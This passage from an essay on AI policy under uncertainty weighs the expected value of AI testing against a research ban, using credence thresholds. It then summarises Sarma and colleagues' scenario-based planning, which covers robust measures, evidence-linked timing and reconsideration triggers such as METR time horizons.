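Testing is worthwhile at any credence above 1%, and a ban at any credence above 12.5%. Someone who gives general AI a 5% chance and someone who gives it 50% should therefore both support the testing programme. A credence of 10%, like Fermi's, would justify testing but not a ban, much as his 10% justified borrowing $2,000 for radium more clearly than it justified secrecy.

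The table makes the ban look better than it is because it leaves out any good that general AI would do. Suppose that good were worth $6 trillion. If general AI was coming, a ban would then be worth $2 trillion instead of $8 trillion, and at a credence of 50% it would just break even. If the good were worth more than $7 trillion, the ban would not be worth its cost even to someone certain that general AI was coming. So a ban is justified only if one expects general AI to do much more harm than good, however confident one is that people will build it.

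Larger stakes change the top row. If the damage were $10 quadrillion, a price one might put on human extinction, a ban would save an expected $8 trillion even at a credence of 0.1%, and would seem a bargain. It then matters a lot where the 0.1% came from. About one American home in 400 has a fire each year, and it makes sense to insure against a risk of that size because people have counted the fires. But if 0.1% only means "I can't rule it out", it could just as easily have been 0.0001%, at which the expected saving is $8 billion and the ban is a terrible deal. The de minimis threshold is useful here because it excludes figures with no evidence behind them as well as figures that are small.

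### Planning without an agreed probability

Governments often have to prepare for events whose probability is disputed. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments use AI forecasts the way defence planners use scenarios. Planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first settling how likely it is. They choose scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and need more preparation than they have had. Governments would likewise prepare for several possible futures instead of trying to settle when general AI will arrive.

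Sarma and colleagues then separate measures that would be useful in any of these futures from those that make sense only if general AI comes soon, or only if it comes late. Experts who can test AI systems would be useful whether general AI arrived in 2030 or 2050. Strict safety rules that take effect immediately make sense mainly if it is close, while a wait-and-see approach to retraining workers makes sense only if it is not.

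They also tie the timing of each measure to a different kind of evidence. Security measures should depend on what systems can do in tests, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a security problem as soon as it exists, even if it isn't for sale. Help for workers can depend on what happens to jobs and wages. But governments need years to set up retraining schemes and better unemployment insurance, so they would have to start before many people lost their jobs.

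Sarma and colleagues want governments to decide in advance what would make them reconsider their plans. One example is an AI system that can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself. METR's latest time horizon for public models is 27 hours, a little over three working days. At the recent rate of doubling, it would reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, in less than six months. Governments that took this trigger seriously would therefore need their new plans almost ready. Yet Sarma and colleagues also warn against triggers that set off a response automatically. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and no single one changed policy much.

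People usually argue for preparing early on the grounds that too little preparation would do more harm than too much. Sarma and colleagues take this argument seriously but point out that it could justify almost any amount of spending, since one can defend each extra dollar by mentioning a catastrophe. They add that badly designed rules can protect large companies from small competitors and discourage research, and that nobody can count the inventions lost as a result. They recommend beginning with measures that are useful in every scenario.

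This is good advice for measures with small downsides, and it would lead to the testing programme in the example. It doesn't settle whether to adopt a measure with large downsides. A ban on research would be a waste in some futures and might save everyone in others, so no government can justify it as useful in all of them. Planners also still need a threshold for deciding which scenarios are plausible enough to include.

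Sarma and colleagues say they do not prescribe values or options. They note that a government official and an investor who accept the same forecast may weigh security against innovation differently. But they also recommend that the United States keep supporting AI research, whatever anyone believes about timelines, and try to stay ahead of other countries. Someone who thinks general AI would probably be a disaster would reject that recommendation, and might still agree with every forecast they cite.
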